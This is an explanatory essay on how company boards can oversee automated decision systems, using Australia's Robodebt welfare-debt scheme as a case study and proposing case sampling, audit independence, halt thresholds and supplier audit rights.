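An accurate average can hide a high error rate in the cases that matter. For example, an insurer that makes 50,000 decisions a year might get 98% of them right, with 200 errors among 47,000 payments and 800 among 3,000 refusals. More than a quarter of its refusals would be wrong.

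Bad news also gets milder on its way up to the board. A reviewer tells her team leader, "We can't read most of the refusals before they go out." The team leader reports a shortage of review capacity. The department's monthly summary describes capacity as "under pressure, with recruitment under way", and the board paper shows an amber light. Each version is true, but only the first would alarm a director. According to *When risk gets lost in the noise* (Shackell and Williams, 2026), directors with a long board pack tend to read what looks central and trust management to have clearly flagged anything alarming.

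Sometimes the supplier knows the answer and the executive doesn't. Sandlin and colleagues note that companies may accept a supplier's claims about accuracy without making sure they can audit or explain the tool's decisions. Management then presents the supplier's assurance to the board as its own.

### The Robodebt scheme

All of these problems except the last appeared in Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple automation, not AI, and *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) argues that this simplicity made the harm entirely predictable. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview.

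Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over a whole year. Robodebt divided that amount evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt would spread her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. She owes nothing, but if her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to owe A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in all. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$2,860.

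Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used mismatches with tax records only as a reason to look at a file. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department asked people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the annual figure, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week.

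Lawyers in a second department, Social Services, had advised in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. A February 2015 paper to the responsible ministers did state that the law would have to change, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should work on this. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee the next month, and that the committee approved, did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary.

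Later warnings did not stop the practice either. Tribunal members repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging could not prove that anyone owed money. Human Services recalculated those people's debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser had reached the same conclusion.

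The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The inquiry learned of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed they owed money. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, with the first payments due between October 2026 and March 2027 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 people had registered, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of people affected at about 450,000 and the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

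### What the three lines of questioning would have found

Robodebt had no board, but its ministers and department heads were in a similar position to directors. We can only infer what these questions would have revealed in late 2016, but the inference is fairly safe because the facts were in records the department already held.

| Line of questioning | Question | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | What happens if someone doesn't reply? | The system averages their income and raises a debt; the 2015 pilot suggested this would happen in about 60% of cases |
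| Fundamental rights | Can someone who owes nothing prove it? | Often only with payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had said to keep them for six months |
| Human review | Who checks a debt before the notice goes out? | Usually nobody |

By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. A comparison of protected groups might not have revealed the problem, because the scheme mainly harmed people with irregular incomes.

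Questions alone might not have stopped the scheme, because an official investigator asked some of them. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, examined whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services first sent him new advice that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to deal with the concern. That was untrue. The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

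The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services about averaging in 2015 and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

Robodebt managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Throughout 2016, their briefings to the minister left out staff concerns and system faults. One witness, quoted in ICAC South Australia's *Lessons from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), said staff did not see it as their role to consider risks beyond those they were explicitly asked about. A director can partly make up for this by ending with an open question,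 such as what worries staff that the board hasn't asked about.

### Asking for records and sampling cases

A director who asks whether a system is lawful will usually hear that the legal department has cleared it. She should ask for the signed advice and the instructions the lawyers received, because their opinion covers only the facts they were given. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it very likely that competent independent advice would have stopped Robodebt, at least until parliament changed the law. It suggested that every similar proposal go to ministers with a formal independent opinion attached.

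The most useful records are those that staff made while doing the work, such as system logs, instructions to reviewers and letters to customers. They are harder to polish for the board than a presentation written for the meeting.

The board can best check averages by looking at individual cases. On the morning of a meeting, the company secretary could draw ten refusals at random from the log, remove the names, and give the directors everything the reviewer saw. Ten cases can expose a common fault but can't rule out a rare one. If 20% of all refusals are wrong, the chance that the ten include at least one mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is 18%, and the board would need 149 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake.

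A random sample of ten Robodebt notices would almost certainly have included several debts calculated by averaging income. Someone would still have had to ask how the department calculated each amount and compare it with the recipient's payslips.

### Hearing from auditors and reviewers

The internal audit department checks an organisation's other departments on behalf of its board. To keep internal audit independent of the system's owner, its head should report to the board's audit committee, which should also decide who holds the job and what they earn. The committee should regularly meet the head without executives present.

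Trish Hyde, who chaired a conference panel on Robodebt, concluded from the evidence that internal audit was "never in the loop" (IIA-Australia, *RoboDebt's Real Lesson*, 2026). Another panellist, the legal scholar Darren O'Donovan, said the people responsible for reviewing and fixing the scheme had designed it.

The board can hire an outside specialist if internal auditors don't know enough about AI to test it. If the audit committee appoints the specialist and receives the drafts directly, management can't quietly let a report lapse. Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help fix Robodebt, but never took delivery of the critical report PwC prepared.

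Directors should also hear from the people who review the system's decisions. A Robodebt whistleblower said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied. Directors could learn about a problem like this by spending an hour with three randomly chosen reviewers, without their managers. The reviewers will speak freely only if they are sure that nobody will punish them for it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that frontline staff have better ways to give feedback and that senior officials spend some time doing frontline work.

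### Fixing the figures that trigger action

After a bad result, managers can nearly always find a reason to wait another month. It helps if the board has already decided which figures must reach it and which will stop the system. Walker and Fallon Smith argue that "continuous monitoring" without specific triggers for a person to step in isn't real oversight. The insurer might adopt these:

| Monthly figure | Tell the board's risk committee | Stop issuing refusals |
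|---|---|---|
| Refusals that took effect before anyone opened the file | More than 10 | More than 100 |
| Planted errors that reviewers missed, out of 60 | More than 20 | More than 40 |
| Appeals that succeeded on documents already in the file | More than 10% | More than 25% |
| Court or tribunal rulings against the method | Any | Any, until an independent lawyer has advised |

These numbers are illustrative, but under these rules the insurer whose reviewers missed 45 of the 60 planted errors would have to stop. Someone other than the system's owner should calculate the figures. The halt should take effect automatically unless the committee votes to continue and records its reasons. During the halt, proposed refusals wait for a careful review, and the insurer keeps paying valid claims.

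Small numbers will cause some false alarms. Suppose 20 patients appeal each month and 5% of appeals normally succeed on documents already in the file. The monthly figure will exceed 10% by chance about once a year. With three-month totals, this would happen about once in eight years, but a real problem could take longer to show up.

A board should set these figures before it commits the money. In Robodebt's pilot, only about 40% of people made contact, so most debts would be based on averaging. According to O'Donovan, the government had locked in the budget before the pilot, which made it hard to change course.

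### Audit rights in supplier contracts

A company has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract and when the contract comes up for renewal. For a tool that affects consequential decisions, it should ask for the right to:

- run its own test cases through the version of the tool that it actually uses
- export the inputs, score, software version and settings for every decision
- see the results of the supplier's own accuracy and bias tests, with the methods
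- send in an independent auditor, and show the findings to regulators and courts
- receive notice of changes in time to test them, and postpone any that fail
- keep the records after the contract ends

The right to run test cases is probably the most valuable, because it lets the company check the tool without relying on the supplier's account of it. Many contracts offer only a right to "reasonable information", which a supplier can satisfy with marketing material.

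Suppliers have some good reasons to resist audits. An auditor could learn trade secrets, and separate audits for a thousand customers would be expensive for everyone. The two sides can agree on an auditor bound by confidentiality, or on one yearly audit that all customers share. A shared audit won't cover a cut-off that the customer chose, so the customer still has to test it.

If the supplier turns down every request, the company can at least analyse its own outcomes, usually without needing permission. The board should then hear plainly that nobody outside the supplier has tested the tool, and decide whether to use it for refusals at all.

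### Recording the follow-up

A board's question achieves little unless someone follows it up. Shackell and Williams suggest that when a credible warning appears, directors should ask what they are telling management to do, by when, and how they will track the work until it is finished. A useful minute might read: "The committee asked how many refusals took effect in May without anyone reading them first. Management did not know. The claims director will report the count from the system logs by July 10, and internal audit will check it." The item stays open until the committee has seen the count.

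Sparse minutes can help directors in court, as they did in *ASIC v Bekier*, but they also make it easier to drop an awkward question. The royal commission's remedy for abandoned legal opinions would suit any company. Within three months of receiving a draft opinion, the department must either have it finalised or record why it decided not to. The commission also recommended a system for telling senior officials about significant tribunal rulings, so that staff can't settle one case and ignore what it means for the others.

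### How many boards get this information

Far more boards discuss AI than audit their company's use of it. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), a survey of US public company directors by their own association, more than 62% of 211 respondents said their boards set aside time for AI. Only 21% had done an audit to find where their company uses it, and just under a quarter had written AI into a committee's responsibilities, as Sandlin and colleagues report. At least about two-thirds of the boards that set aside time for AI had therefore not done such an audit.

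The consultancy Protiviti and the director network BoardProspects surveyed 772 board members and executives worldwide and found that only 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting (Protiviti, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 2026). Walker and Fallon Smith cite a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of non-executive directors thought their boards' practices were inadequate for overseeing AI. Protiviti and Gartner both sell advice to companies, so they benefit from findings like these.

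None of these figures shows how many boards see refusals by group, the results of planted errors or a random sample of cases. That number is probably small, because most of the boards in the NACD survey had not yet established where their companies use AI.

Investors may push boards to do more. In late 2025, EY spoke with institutional investors that manage US$55 trillion in assets, and they wanted to know who briefs the board on AI and how often (EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*). A company could answer both questions by naming the executive who owns the system.

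### Objections to this kind of questioning

Some directors worry that reading individual cases amounts to managing the company instead of overseeing it. Robodebt offers some support for that concern. It was one of 51 budget proposals from a single minister's area, and the cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that ministers had neither the time nor, in most cases, the ability to re-examine what their departments had checked.

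A board with 300 entries in its decision register can't examine them all either. But if screening identifies 12 that could seriously harm someone, a committee can cover them all in a year by looking at three each quarter, which takes three hours at an hour per system. The directors also have to stay out of the decisions themselves. If they find a wrong refusal, they should ask how many others are like it and send it back to management, who can correct the case and change the cut-off. With that limit, directors can still look at cases, though the objection is a good reason to choose the systems carefully.

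Another objection is that standard questions produce rehearsed answers, and they do when management can answer by ticking a box. The Robodebt proposal came with a checklist indicating that no legislation was needed, and the ministers relied on it. Witnesses at the inquiry described pressure on staff to stick to talking points, which kept staff from judging for themselves whether the points were accurate.

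Managers will find it much harder to rehearse an answer about a case picked at random that morning. Directors can also change which systems they examine and ask the person who did the work to explain it. Some questions should stay the same so that the board can compare the figures over time. Preparing for these is useful if it leads a manager to count the unread refusals before every meeting.

Cost is the hardest objection to answer for small companies, which may have no internal auditors and no influence over their suppliers. Suppose a letting agency with 30 employees uses a tool to screen tenants and refuses 400 people a year. It can't afford a specialist audit, and 400 refusals may be too few to show a modest difference between groups. But at ten minutes each, an employee could read all 400 files in about 67 hours a year. Each quarter, the agency's outside accountant could choose ten of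 those files for a director to check, which would take the director under two hours.

If even that is too much, the agency can use the tool only to put applications in order and have a person read the file and decide before any applicant is refused. A wrong score that keeps an applicant from finding a home does as much harm at a small agency as at a large one.
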